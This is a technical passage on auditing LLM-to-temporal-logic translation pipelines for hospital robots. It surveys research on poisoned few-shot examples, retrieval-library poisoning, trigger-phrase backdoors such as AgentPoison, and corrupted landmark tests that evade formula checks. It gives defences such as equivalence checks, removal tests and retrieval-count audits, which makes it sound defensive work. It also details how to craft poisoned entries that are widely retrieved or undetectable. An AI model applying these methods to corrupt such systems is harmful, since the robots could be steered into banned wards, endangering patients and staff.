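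These models are old and their answers were single labels, so we can infer little about formulas from the percentages. The attack's design still matters because a reviewer could check every formula in a library and miss it. The request text needs checking too, most easily by comparing it with a saved copy. Having a model reword the examples is a weaker defence. When He and colleagues had GPT-4 do this, accuracy on film reviews recovered from 20.4% to 80.2% when the attack added strings of text, but only from 18.5% to 52.1% when it used synonyms. Rewording could also change what a request in a formula library means.

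The 2024 contextual backdoor attack by Liu and colleagues, which poisoned examples of robot programs, also worked on a simulated robot arm. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the attack succeeded in 83.3% of cases. When the trigger word was absent, the model still wrote a compromised program in 6.7% of cases. Liu and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples from one in eight to all eight. Poisoning more examples made the attack succeed more often, but it also produced more compromised programs without the trigger, which would make the attack easier to notice.

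On a picture-comparison task, the attack succeeded 94.3% of the time against Gemini and 90.5% against GPT-3.5-turbo. Gemini also wrote twice as many compromised programs when no trigger was present. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because Gemini learned better from examples in general. The wording of the poisoned examples also mattered a lot. Other language models had refined it over 20 rounds, and with randomly chosen examples instead, the attack succeeded only 20.6% of the time. A careless mistake may therefore do less harm than a crafted example, at least when the goal is as unnatural as calling a planted function, though copying one wrong temporal operator departs much less from the task.

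### Do newer models resist a wrong example?

The most direct test on recent models gives little reason to count on a better model to recognize a bad example and ignore it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,500 questions for *When Context Misleads*, in seven subjects including physics, history and statistics. Each prompt contained several examples that followed the same false rule, often taken from real pseudoscience, with hints in the text that the rule was, for example, somebody's personal theory. The model then had to answer a question about the real world.

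The main score is the percentage of answers that followed the true rule, excluding answers that followed neither the true rule nor the false one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.08%. The other five models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored between 13.56% and 44.78%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored lowest.

Size did not help within the Qwen3 family either. From the smallest base model tested to the 14-billion-parameter version, accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%, but the share of answers that followed the true rule fell from 27.58% to 24.12%. Removing the examples raised that share by about 30 percentage points on average, while removing only the sentence that stated the false rule raised it by less than eight points.

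Li and colleagues made all the examples agree, whereas one altered pair in a translation library would usually sit among correct ones, so their figures may overstate the danger. But the figures could also understate it, because their models had textbook knowledge that contradicted the examples, and a translator has no such knowledge of whether this hospital's "avoid" is permanent.

Other findings are mixed on whether models adopt reversed labels from their examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports tests of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on eight classification tasks. Correct examples raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%. Examples with every label reversed lowered it but never made the model adopt the opposite meanings. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model did reverse its labels on some tasks when it reasoned step by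 step. Prior knowledge kept performance fairly stable when there were few faulty examples, but with 40 faulty examples accuracy halved on two reasoning tasks.

Several reports suggest that more capable models are more easily misled by bad examples. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which larger models were better at overriding their training when examples contradicted it. *Rethinking Reasoning*, a survey of backdoor attacks by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), reports that models that reason better were more susceptible to examples with poisoned reasoning. This makes sense because few-shot prompting relies on a model's ability to follow a new convention from a few examples. An operator who upgrades the translator should repeat the tests below rather than assume that the new model will ignore a bad entry.

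### Checking each pair

A library of 137 short pairs is small enough to check in full. The reviewer should write a formula for each stored request before seeing the stored formula. This takes longer than reading the pair together, but seeing a plausible formula first can easily persuade the reviewer that it is correct.

A language model can supply a second opinion if it works without the library. But agreement among several models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they make the same mistakes. Newcomb and Ochoa tested 15 requirements, one of which allowed manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of the formulas that six models produced for it were right. Many of the others stated that override was permitted when neither condition applied, which sounds correct but doesn't forbid override when either condition does apply.

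The next step is to compare the reviewer's formula with the stored one by logical equivalence, since two correct formulas can look different. In tests by Aruta and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without examples got 69.4% of its formulas right, but only 21.3% matched the reference answer as text. A satisfiability checker can do the comparison by searching for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ, then for one that satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ, where φ is the reviewer's formula and ψ is the stored one. If neither trace exists, the formulas are equivalent.

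When the formulas are not equivalent, the two answers show whether each one allows traces that the other forbids. For the altered "avoid" pair, the argument about position j showed that no trace satisfies φ ∧ ¬ψ, but the return trip through the ward satisfies ψ ∧ ¬φ, so the stored formula permits a trip that the reviewer's formula forbids. This kind of result deserves attention before cases where the stored formula is too strict, because those usually become apparent when the planner fails.

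This comparison works well on lifted pairs, where both formulas use atom_1 and atom_2. It can fail on finished translations, where one formula may use `lab` and the other `lab_reached`. Aruta and colleagues abandoned formal equivalence partly for this reason and used a language model as judge, although the judges' agreement with human experts varied widely. An equivalence check also can't reveal an error that the reviewer and the entry's writer both made, and it doesn't check the wording of the request or any explanation stored with the formula.

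If the reviewer's formula and the stored one disagree, the best person to decide which is right may be a nurse who has never seen LTL. The reviewer can describe a distinguishing trace, one that satisfies only one of the two formulas, and ask the nurse about it in ordinary language: "The robot delivers the samples and comes back through the isolation ward. Is that all right?" Andresel and colleagues describe a system called LLMon, by Cohen and colleagues, that uses such traces to help users choose between readings. The reviewer can also keep a small set of traces for each common pattern and check every entry of that pattern against them.

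| What the robot does | F lab ∧ G ¬isolation | ¬isolation U lab | F lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the long route to the lab and stays there | True | True | True |
| Goes through the ward to the lab and stays there | False | False | True |
| Takes the long route to the lab, then returns through the ward | False | True | True |
| Stops in the hall and stays there | False | False | False |

Only the third row separates the original formula from the altered one. Both would have passed a test set made up only of trips that end at the lab. Traces test only the cases somebody thought of, so it helps to include what happens after the goal as well as before it. They also depend on the person's answer, and a nurse who assumes the robot always waits at the lab may not see why the third row matters.

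### Removing one example at a time

The operator has to test how the example pairs affect this particular translator, because reading them doesn't show it. The test needs a fixed set of requests, ideally with known correct formulas. The pipeline translates each request with its normal examples, then again with each example removed in turn, and the operator checks whether the resulting formulas are logically equivalent. If removing the altered pair changes ¬isolation U lab back to F lab ∧ G ¬isolation, that pair is the source of the error.

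When a pair is removed from a retrieval pipeline, its place in the prompt can be left empty or filled by the next most similar pair. Leaving it empty is better for finding a cause, because the test then isolates the effect of the removed pair. Filling it is better for deciding on a repair, because it shows what deleting the entry would do in practice. An entry that none of the test requests retrieves remains untested, so the test set should include a request close to each stored request.

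A single changed answer is weak evidence, because many translators vary from one run to the next. Newcomb and Ochoa ran each request five times in separate sessions and counted how often two runs gave formulas with the same structure. The average ranged from 37% for GPT 5.2 to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. GPT 5.2 also had the highest single-attempt accuracy, at 83%, and some of its varying formulas were equivalent. Comparing the formulas' meanings rather than their text removes some of this noise, and repeating each condition reduces it further. Forty requests with five examples each, tested under six conditions with ten runs per condition, come to 2,400 translations, which a program can easily run overnight.

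An influential example can be a good one. The 15 pairs that Andresel and colleagues removed were good, and accuracy fell without them. The test is best used to choose which pairs to recheck, starting with those whose removal makes a formula stronger or brings it closer to the known answer.

A related check is to translate each stored request using only the other pairs, then compare the result with the stored formula. This needs no separate answer key, but it will raise many false alarms with a small model, given that Qwen2.5-14B got only half of the hard requests right without closely matching examples.

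The method is weakest when several bad entries reinforce the same error. If three pairs all teach the translator that "avoid" is temporary, removing any one leaves two behind, and the output may not change. Removing pairs in groups helps, for example all pairs that use U or all pairs from one contributor. Running the requests with no examples is also useful, but only if the translator does reasonably well without them. The method will miss an entry that teaches an error the translator tends to make anyway, because the output is wrong with or without the entry. It will also miss an entry that takes effect only when a secret trigger word appears.

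### Examples that are correct but one-sided

Every check so far assumes that at least one pair is wrong. Suppose the library has a dozen pairs about bans, all of them requests like "Stay out of atom_2 until you have reached atom_1", with the formula ¬atom_2 U atom_1. Each pair is correct, so an independent reviewer will write the same formula and the equivalence check will pass. Removing one pair leaves eleven like it. But when the nurse says "stay out of the isolation ward", with no end condition, the translator has seen only temporary bans and may treat this one as temporary too.

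An attacker could create this imbalance by adding correct pairs or by deleting the permanent bans. It could also develop without an attacker, for instance if the hospital saves translations of its most common requests as new examples.

No published experiment tests one-sided examples in a translator that writes formulas, but work on simpler tasks suggests they could matter. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small base models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then asked about a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or less for every model. Liu attributes this to the models treating the example labels as the only possible answers, whether or not those labels were correct. When the labels were a mixture of nonsense words, the right answer also had almost no probability. With Qwen3-8B, changing one of the eight labels to "dog" raised accuracy from zero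 to 42%. Base models are not trained to follow instructions, and the effect was smaller in one instruction-tuned model prompted in the usual chat format.

Two other studies also found that examples with correct answers can do harm. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that rewriting examples without making them incorrect could still reduce accuracy considerably, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data rather than prompts, so their result is only an analogy. They altered the reasoning in training examples but kept the questions and the correct final answers. The trained models then gave the response the attacker wanted on more than 70% of questions about an unrelated target topic, while their scores on standard benchmarks rose by 10% to 15%. A library update that improves average accuracy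 could likewise contain a bias that the average doesn't show.

The reviewer has to examine the whole set of examples to detect one-sidedness. Counting the pairs by pattern (visits, permanent bans, temporary bans, orderings) will show whether a pattern is missing, and comparing the counts with those from an earlier saved copy will reveal deletions. If the pipeline retrieves examples, the reviewer should also count the pairs in actual prompts, because a balanced library can still supply five temporary bans to one request.

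The most useful tests are pairs of requests that differ by a few words but need different formulas, such as "Go to the lab and stay out of the isolation ward" and "Stay out of the isolation ward until you reach the lab". If the translator gives ¬isolation U lab for both, it has failed to distinguish a permanent ban from a temporary one, even if every example it read was correct. Adding an example of a permanent ban to the prompt may fix this. Liu's result with one changed label in eight suggests that a single contrasting example can help but may not be enough, so the operator should run both requests again after adding it.

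## Estimating how many requests one bad entry reaches

A bad pair in a retrieval library can change a goal only when the retriever selects it. How often that happens depends on what people ask for and what other pairs the library holds, so the same wrong formula could alter a hundred goals a month in one hospital and none in another. An operator can measure this with little effort and use the result to help decide which entries to check first.

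### How the retriever picks examples

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It helps to picture each list as an arrow. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

similarity(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| |e|)

Here q is the embedding of the request, e is the embedding of a stored entry, and |q| and |e| are their lengths as vectors. The dot product q · e multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the products. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If every vector has length 1, the score is q · e.

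Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the nurse's request has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and three library pairs have (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their scores are 0.96, 0.8 and 0.6. A top-k retriever puts the k highest-scoring entries into the translator's prompt, so with k = 2 it includes the pairs that scored 0.96 and 0.8. A plain top-k rule has no minimum score, so it would include the top two pairs even if they had scored only 0.2 and 0.1.

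Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) describe agents whose retriever compares a new request only with the stored requests. Each stored answer is retrieved with its request, whatever the answer contains. In a library that works this way, if someone changed the formula in the "avoid" pair but left the request alone, the pair would enter exactly the same prompts as before.

### From reach to altered goals

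The expected damage from one bad entry over a given period is

altered goals = requests × reach × uptake

Reach is the share of requests whose prompts include the entry, and uptake is the share of those requests in which the entry changes the goal. The table applies the formula to a hospital with 2,000 route requests a month. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Bad entry | Reach | Uptake | Altered goals per month | Chance that 50 random test requests include an altered goal |
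|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed example in every prompt | 100% | 5% | 100 | 92% |
| Library pair that resembles many requests | 40% | 10% | 80 | 87% |
| Library pair that resembles one kind of request | 2% | 60% | 24 | 45% |

The narrowly retrieved pair does the least total damage despite its high uptake, but a tester who tries 50 random requests will probably miss it.

The ranking depends heavily on uptake. If the fixed example changed only 1% of goals, it would alter 20 a month, fewer than the narrow pair's 24. The formula also doesn't measure harm. The narrow pair could do more harm while altering fewer goals if, for example, all 24 were requests to stay out of the isolation ward.

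Uptake should include only the goals that change because of the entry. Translators make mistakes with clean examples too, so an operator who counts every wrong goal in the requests the entry reaches will overestimate uptake.

### One added rule and 20 commands

*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of reach. It tested a simulated military mission-control system that directs drones and ground robots around a set of guarded gates. For each operator command, the system retrieves three of 60 policy rules and gives them to a language model, which assigns the tasks. The attacker could add rules but not edit existing ones, and knew the embedding model but not the commands.

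A single added rule entered the prompt for 17 of the 20 test commands. If all 61 rules had entered prompts equally often, each would have appeared for about one command. With five added rules, the attacker's text filled an average of 2.65 of the three places for rules in each prompt, and adding more rules made little difference.

Solanki and colleagues counted a mission as a failure whenever an added rule appeared in the prompt, whatever the model then told the robots to do. Their count therefore measures how many missions an added rule reached, not how many decisions went wrong. They describe the result as corrupting mission decisions, but they don't report how often the model followed the rule, and it might have ignored the rule in some of the 17 cases.

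The attacker also knew more about the commands than "no knowledge of the requests" suggests, because they were easy to guess in outline, as a hospital's requests would be. Nineteen of the 20 commands mention a gate, and the added rule used vocabulary common to every type of mission.

Some simple algebra explains why one rule can reach so many commands. Take n requests with embeddings q₁ to qₙ and an entry with embedding e, all of length 1. The entry's average similarity to the requests is

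(q₁ · e + q₂ · e + … + qₙ · e) / n = q̄ · e,

where q̄ is the average of the request embeddings. This is largest when e points in the same direction as q̄. An entry close to the average request is therefore fairly similar to all of them, though perhaps not the best match for any.

A bad entry can reach many requests without being the best match for any of them. Suppose each prompt includes the three highest-scoring entries, and the third-best honest entry for each request scores 0.78. A bad entry that scores 0.95 on one request and 0.60 on the rest enters one prompt, while one that scores 0.80 on every request enters them all. In the mission-control test, the added rule ranked first for "Secure all the gates" with a score of 0.8436, ahead of an honest rule with 0.8315. It ranked third for a command about an unknown vehicle, with 0.8310, and still entered the prompt. These scores are so close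 that filtering by score would not have separated the added rule from the honest ones.

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) showed that a few planted passages could turn up in the results for a broad range of queries, including queries on subjects the attacker had not prepared for.

### A detector with a perfect score

Solanki and colleagues also built a defence called CLD-KB, which runs two checks on each retrieved rule and removes any rule that fails either one. The first check is a one-class SVM, a standard method that learns a boundary around known good examples and flags anything outside it. The second measures the distance from the rule to the closest rule in each of the rule base's three categories (workflow, rules of engagement, and capability), then subtracts the smallest distance from the largest. The difference should be large for a legitimate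 rule, which should be close to its own category and far from the others, and small for a rule that uses vocabulary from all three, which should be about equally far from each.

CLD-KB caught all 24 attack rules, flagged none of the 60 legitimate ones, and added only about 7 milliseconds per mission. DBSCAN and LOF, two common outlier detectors, caught none, because a rule near the average request is not an outlier. K-means and isolation forests caught 13 of the 24. A one-class SVM on its own caught all 24 but flagged one legitimate rule.

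The perfect score is limited evidence for the defence. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the rule base is small, that the defence relies on the three categories, and that they have not tested attackers who adapt to it. They wrote the attack rules themselves and set the threshold for the category check midway between those rules and the honest ones. They also tested the detector on the same honest rules they had used to set it up, so the result does not show how it would handle an honest rule added later.

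The published formulas suggest that such a rule could easily set off a false alarm. In the category check, a stored rule's closest neighbour in its own category is itself, at distance zero, unless the code excludes it. This inflates the difference for stored rules but not for new ones. The SVM has a similar problem. It measures closeness as e^(−0.1 × squared distance), and with 768 standardized numbers per rule, two different rules are typically at a squared distance of about 1,500. Even at a tenth of that distance, the closeness is below one in a million, so any rule the SVM had not already stored would probably be treated as foreign. If so, comparing the rule base with a saved list of approved rules would work just as well, without embeddings.

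In a translation pipeline, the category check suits landmarks better than example pairs. An example library has natural groups, such as visits, permanent bans, temporary bans and orderings, but legitimate pairs often belong to several. For instance, "Visit atom_1 and avoid atom_2" is both a visit and a ban, and a good library should include such pairs. A landmark description that resembles wards, offices and storerooms equally well, however, is probably too broad. In either case, the check can't detect a changed formula or location test if the embedding covers only the text beside it.

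CLD-KB also deletes flagged rules permanently and automatically. For an example library, it would be safer to set a flagged pair aside until someone has read it, since losing a good pair can make translations worse.

### Entries that wait for a trigger

A bad entry can be retrieved for almost no ordinary requests but very often for a few specific ones. Chen and colleagues designed an attack, AgentPoison, that plants examples the retriever picks when a request contains a particular phrase. They tuned the phrase so that the embeddings of requests containing it would be close together and far from those of normal requests. Tuning the phrase required access to an embedding model, but phrases tuned on one model often worked on others.

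AgentPoison tested poisoning attacks on three agents, for driving, answering questions and managing health records, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. The poisoned examples numbered 20 among about 23,000 driving records, four among 10,000 question-answering passages, and two among 700 health-record examples. The paper gives the poisoning rate as under 0.1%, but two in 700 is nearly 0.3%.

When the phrase was present, every retrieved example was planted in an average of 81.2% of tests, and in those tests the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. Accuracy on requests without the phrase fell by an average of only 0.74 percentage points. Multiplying 81.2% by 59.4% gives 48%, yet 62.6% of all tests ended in the outcome the attacker wanted. One likely reason is that the 81.2% excludes prompts that mixed planted and honest examples, and a mixture may be enough. An operator should therefore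 count an entry as reaching a request whenever it appears in the prompt, even alongside honest examples.

The size of the collection also mattered. The health-record agent started with four stored examples, and almost every attack on it worked, so Chen and colleagues enlarged its memory to 700 examples to make the test harder. A new hospital library with a dozen pairs would be similarly vulnerable, because each pair competes with few others for a place in the prompt.

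The relevant number for the damage formula is how often people use the phrase. If only the attacker knows it, the expected damage to ordinary requests is close to zero, but if it is a common word in the hospital, the entry behaves like any other narrowly retrieved pair.

### Evidence from code generation

Of the systems that have been measured, those that retrieve example programs most resemble a translator that writes formulas. Their output also follows a formal grammar, and deleting one check can make a program unsafe even though it still works.

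In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 12,053 secure functions in four programming languages. For each request, they added an existing vulnerable function that resembled the request, and a retriever then chose one example for the prompt. They used an embedding-based retriever and BM25, which ranks entries by the words they share with the request.

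| | Embedding retriever | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for which the retriever chose a flawed example | 38% | 5% |
| Flawed code from CodeLlama, before and after | 29%, 48% | 27%, 33% |
| Flawed code from GPT-4o, before and after | 26%, 42% | 27%, 30% |

With the embedding retriever, dividing CodeLlama's rise of 19 percentage points by a reach of 38% suggests an uptake of about one half. For GPT-4o the figure is about 42%. The same calculation for CodeLlama with BM25 gives an impossible 120%, which shows how rough these estimates are. A language model judged whether each program was flawed, and a manual check found it was right 72% to 84% of the time, depending on the programming language.

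BM25 looks safer mainly because it is bad at finding relevant examples. It ranked the right function first for 14% of requests, compared with 79% for the embedding retriever. If a hospital switched to BM25, its good pairs would reach fewer requests too.

The poisoning barely changed the textual similarity between the generated code and the secure reference version, which is a separate measure from the retrieval score. It went from 0.77 to 0.75 for CodeLlama and stayed at 0.75 for GPT-4o. Someone monitoring the system by comparing the text of its output with reference answers would have seen almost no change, even though the share of flawed programs rose by more than half. Comparing formulas as text would have the same problem, since ¬G isolation and G ¬isolation contain the same symbols but mean different things.

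Lin and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not predict the requests and so had to add flawed versions of typical functions. When the attacker added flawed examples equal in number to a fifth of the collection, their reach was only 9%, and CodeLlama's share of flawed programs rose from 29% to 36%. To match the 42% reach of a few targeted examples, the attacker needed one flawed example for every function in the collection.

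This seems to conflict with the single rule that reached 17 of 20 commands, probably because the collections differ. Twelve thousand functions cover a wide range of tasks, so there is no useful average request, and most requests have a close legitimate match. Lin and colleagues also used flawed code as they found it, while Solanki and colleagues worded their rule so that many requests would retrieve it. A hospital's example library is much more like the 60 rules than the 12,053 functions, so the 9% is little reassurance to its operator.

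In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) used the same collection but constructed their poisoned examples. They took 85 correct functions for tasks they expected someone to request and removed a protection from each without changing its purpose. The 85 made up 0.7% of the enlarged collection. All of them appeared among the top three examples for their intended requests, and the three models tested reproduced the planned flaw in 80% to 93% of cases. The retriever still picked all 85 when the requests were reworded.

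A defence that added security advice to the prompt lowered the attack's success rate to between 40% and 71%. The advice made the model less likely to use the poisoned code it was given, but in the detailed results for Code Llama, 84 of the 85 poisoned functions still entered the prompt.

When Gadey and colleagues replaced the poisoned functions with correct ones, Code Llama still wrote the flaw in 25 of the 85 cases, compared with 79 when the examples were poisoned. Poisoning therefore caused at least 54 of those 79 flaws, and the exact number depends on how many requests had the flaw both times. The measured rate also depended on the judge. One model found the planned flaw in 80% of a set of programs by Qwen 3.5, and another found it in all of them. A pipeline that produces LTL can avoid this problem by using an equivalence check instead of a judge.

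The most useful result for the damage formula comes from 50 further tasks that the attack was not designed for. At least one poisoned function entered the prompt for eight of them, and six of those eight outputs were flawed. That is a reach of 16% and an uptake of 75%, which multiply to 12% of tasks. Eight cases is a very small sample, the reach is for all 85 functions together, and some of the six flaws might have occurred without the poisoning. Still, the result suggests that a poisoned example can cause flaws in tasks well outside its intended target when the retriever selects it.

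A poisoned entry that is retrieved often does not necessarily change many outputs. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of planting a false answer in a question-answering system. On one set of 100 questions, one method's documents ranked first 90% of the time but changed only 30% to 46% of the answers. Documents from the paper's own method ranked first 47% of the time and changed 86% to 91%. These were single runs on a collection with little more than a hundred genuine passages, so the exact numbers mean little, but they show why an operator can't estimate damage from retrieval counts alone.

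### What placeholders do to reach

Lifting probably has a large effect on how many requests a bad pair reaches. This is an inference from how retrieval works, because no published test seems to have compared the same library with and without names.

Suppose 200 of the hospital's 2,000 monthly requests ask the robot to visit one place and avoid another, and 20 of those 200 name the lab and the isolation ward. A stored pair that names those two rooms will match the 20 especially well. After lifting, a pair with the same structure matches all 200, which raises the share of requests a bad entry affects from 1% to as much as 10%.

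The effect is weaker if the library has many pairs with that structure. If the library has 12 correct pairs besides the bad one, each prompt includes three of the 13, and the wording of requests doesn't favour any of them, the bad pair will enter about 46 of the 200 prompts. It will usually appear beside two correct examples of the same pattern, which may also make the model less likely to copy its error. So it makes sense to store several pairs for each important structure, preferably written by different people. A structure with only one pair is the most exposed, because that pair will enter nearly every relevant prompt.

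This would be easy to test. Andresel and colleagues included several wordings of the same formula in their 70 test requests. Running a set like this through the retriever twice, once with names and once with placeholders, would show how much the counts change.

### Counting retrievals in the request log

An operator can measure reach without running the translator, by passing logged requests from a typical period through the usual lifting and retrieval steps and recording which entries the retriever picks. An entry's reach is the number of requests it is picked for divided by the total number of requests. This needs only the embedding model, so thousands of requests should take minutes, and many will be duplicates after lifting. Fixed examples and the domain file don't need counting, because they go into every prompt.

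The baseline for these counts is the average reach, which is 3/137, or about 2.2%, with three places per prompt and 137 pairs. A pair that reaches 30% of requests stands out, but it may not be poisoned. If a third of all requests are simple deliveries, the best example of a simple delivery should have a high count. Reviewers can use the counts to decide which formulas to check first, with the methods already described for individual pairs, but a high count does not show that a formula is wrong.

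The kinds of requests that retrieve an entry matter as well as their number. If a pair about avoiding a room keeps appearing for requests about recharging or patrols, it is more suspicious than a pair retrieved more often by a single kind of request. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) presents a tool that automates both checks for large collections. The tool looks for hubs, entries that turn up for unusually many queries, and tests whether those queries come from unrelated groups. Against known attacks, it found 90% of the planted hubs with an alert budget of 0.2% and all of them with 0.4%.

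In a library of 137 pairs, 0.2% is less than one pair, so those results don't carry over directly. The tool's scoring may not either. It divides each count's deviation from the median by the typical deviation, so that a few extreme entries can't distort the scale. If the retriever leaves more than half of the pairs unused, which could easily happen in a small library, the median and the typical deviation are both zero and the score is undefined. Sorting the pairs by count is good enough at this size.

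The review should start at the top of that list, but pairs that appear for requests containing a ban should move up, because an error there can send the robot into a ward. Any pair whose count has jumped since the last audit should also move up, especially a new one that has displaced an older pair. The operator should repeat the audit after changing the embedding model or the number of examples per prompt, since either can change every count. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of examples from one to three, the share of flawed code among the retrieved examples rose from 41% to 44% with the embedding retriever.

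A low count is weaker evidence than a high one. An entry that reaches one request in 500 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a log of 500 requests. Entries with a secret trigger will have a count of zero however long the log is. The reviewer should therefore check the most retrieved pairs first, then those never retrieved in the log. Some will serve rare but important requests, such as an evacuation, and should stay. Removing the others loses almost nothing and leaves fewer unused pairs among which a triggered entry could go unnoticed.

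To estimate uptake for a pair that still looks doubtful, the operator can run the removal test on a sample of the requests that pair reached. If the pair reaches 300 of 2,000 monthly requests and changes the goal in 12 of 100 sampled from those 300, it alters about 36 goals a month, whether it improves them or makes them worse.

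## Checking the tables that tie words to places and predicates

A robot can go to the wrong room even when the lifted formula, such as F atom_1 ∧ G ¬atom_2, is correct, because the places that replace the placeholders come from the landmark table. An error in a place's entry can affect every request that mentions that place, and checking the worked examples won't reveal it.

### How Lang2LTL gets from a phrase to a place

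Liu and colleagues write each entry in Lang2LTL's landmark table as k : (z, f), where k is the identifier, or key, z is the description and f is the location test. The test returns 1 if the robot is at the place and 0 otherwise.

For the nurse's request, the matcher picks the entry whose description scores highest for similarity to "the isolation ward". That entry's key replaces the placeholder, which gives F lab ∧ G ¬isolation. The ban holds as long as the entry's test returns 0 at every step of the route.

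The matcher therefore uses only the description, the formula shows only the key, and the route depends only on the test. The sample entry that Liu and colleagues print, for a supermarket, gives an address, opening hours and a phone number but no test. Someone who reviews a table in that form will not see the test that determines the robot's route.

The matcher always returns an entry, even when nothing in the table fits. If two places have the same description, such as two branches of one coffee chain, Lang2LTL picks between them at random. A second entry described as "isolation ward" would therefore misdirect about half of the requests that mention the ward, and staff who repeated a failed request might see it succeed.

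In tests on 2,100 commands in 21 cities, Lang2LTL found the right phrases 98.0% of the time and matched them to the right entry 98.2% of the time. However, GPT-4 wrote the test phrases from the same database entries that the matcher searched. A nurse's own words would probably resemble those entries less closely.

### Corrupting the key, the description or the test

Suppose the hospital also has a storeroom off the corridor. The table shows what happens to the nurse's request when someone changes one part of the data.

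| Change | Finished formula | Does the formula keep the robot out of the ward? | Does the formula look wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | F lab ∧ G ¬isolation | Yes | No |
| Someone renames the key `isolation` to `storeroom_2` | F lab ∧ G ¬storeroom_2 | Yes | Yes |
| Someone moves the description "isolation ward" to the storeroom's entry | F lab ∧ G ¬storeroom | No | Yes |
| The test for `isolation` now returns 1 in the storeroom and 0 in the ward | F lab ∧ G ¬isolation | No | No |

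The renamed key does no harm here because the description and test still belong to the ward, but it could do harm elsewhere. If an engineer once wrote a standing rule `G ¬isolation` for all night deliveries, that rule now uses a key with no test. Tumova and colleagues define a labelling function that marks each robot state with the propositions that are true there and leaves the rest false. A planner that followed this convention without checking for unknown names would find `isolation` false everywhere and the rule always satisfied. The planner should reject the formula instead. Duplicate keys also need a check, since many JSON parsers silently keep only the last of two entries with the same key.

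A changed description in the landmark table makes the matcher choose another key. A reviewer can notice this by comparing the formula with the nurse's words, but only if the keys are readable. If the formula is F room_108 ∧ G ¬room_214, the reviewer has to look up both rooms, and the formula will seem correct because the landmark table wrongly describes room 214 as the isolation ward. The names shown to reviewers should come from a different source, such as the list of door signs.

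The changed test is the hardest to catch. The short route takes the robot through the pharmacy, the ward and the lab. With the original test, the planner sees the word

{pharmacy}, {isolation}, {lab}, {lab}, ...

which violates G ¬isolation at the second position. With the changed test, the same drive produces

{pharmacy}, { }, {lab}, {lab}, ...

and G ¬isolation holds throughout, so a planner that prefers short routes will go through the ward.

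Every check that looks only at formulas will pass. The formula is satisfiable and logically equivalent to the correct one, and if someone translates it back into English for the nurse, she will agree that it is what she asked for. The robot's log will show that it never entered `isolation`, because the log uses the same test. A safety guardrail can miss the error too if, like the one in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), it builds its constraints from the robot's own map.

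Requests to visit the ward would expose the error. If someone asks the robot to take masks to the isolation ward, it will deliver them to the storeroom and a nurse will complain. Each successful visit is therefore evidence that the test for that place works, but a place that appears only in bans gets no such visits. Hospitals often have such places, and mistakes about them usually matter most.

An attacker could avoid even this evidence by shrinking the ward's region rather than moving it. Suppose the test now returns 1 only in the far half of the ward. Deliveries to the ward still arrive, but the robot can cut through the near half without breaking the ban. If the new test f′ returns 1 only in states where the old test f did, any route that kept f at 0 also keeps f′ at 0, so the new ban allows every route the old one did, along with some new ones. Enlarging a region, by contrast, weakens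 a requirement to reach it. If the lab's region includes the corridor outside, the robot can satisfy F lab without entering the lab.

### When a phrase matches a weaker predicate

The same kind of matching can also apply to the conditions and actions in a request. *Defining and Monitoring Complex Robot Activities via LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning* (2025) reuses Lang2LTL for phrases such as "call the support robot". *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* describes a system with only three predicates, `near`, `pick` and `release`, so every request has to fit one of them.

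Suppose the hospital's planner has two predicates for the drug cabinet. `closed` means the door is shut and `locked` means the bolt is across. A pharmacist tells the robot, "Wait in the pharmacy until the cabinet is secured," and means locked. The right formula is

pharmacy U locked.

If the matcher chooses `closed` instead of `locked`, the result is `pharmacy U closed`, and the robot may leave as soon as the cabinet door shuts. `closed` is the weaker predicate because it is true whenever `locked` is true, and at other times as well. An attacker could cause this mismatch by adding the word "secured" to the description of `closed`, even if the domain file defines both predicates correctly.

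A weaker predicate makes F, G and the right-hand side of U easier to satisfy, but it makes a ban stricter. "Never pull the cabinet door while it is secured" should become G ¬(pull ∧ locked). With the weaker predicate it becomes G ¬(pull ∧ closed), and the robot can't open the cabinet at all. Staff would report that within a day, but they might never notice a robot that leaves the pharmacy a few seconds early.

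It is best to start by listing pairs of predicates in which one implies the other, such as locked and closed, or delivered and unloaded. For each pair, the operator can ask staff which words they use for the stronger condition and check that the matcher maps those words to the right predicate. If departments mean different things by "secured", no single table entry is right for all of them, and the system should ask the user which meaning is intended.

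### What grounding loses without an attacker

*Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that scores each step separately. It covers three settings, which are search and rescue, traffic-light control and a warehouse. Each item includes the correct phrases, lifted formula and grounded formula, along with one trace that the finished formula should accept and one that it should reject. The table gives the best result for each step, in percent.

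| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
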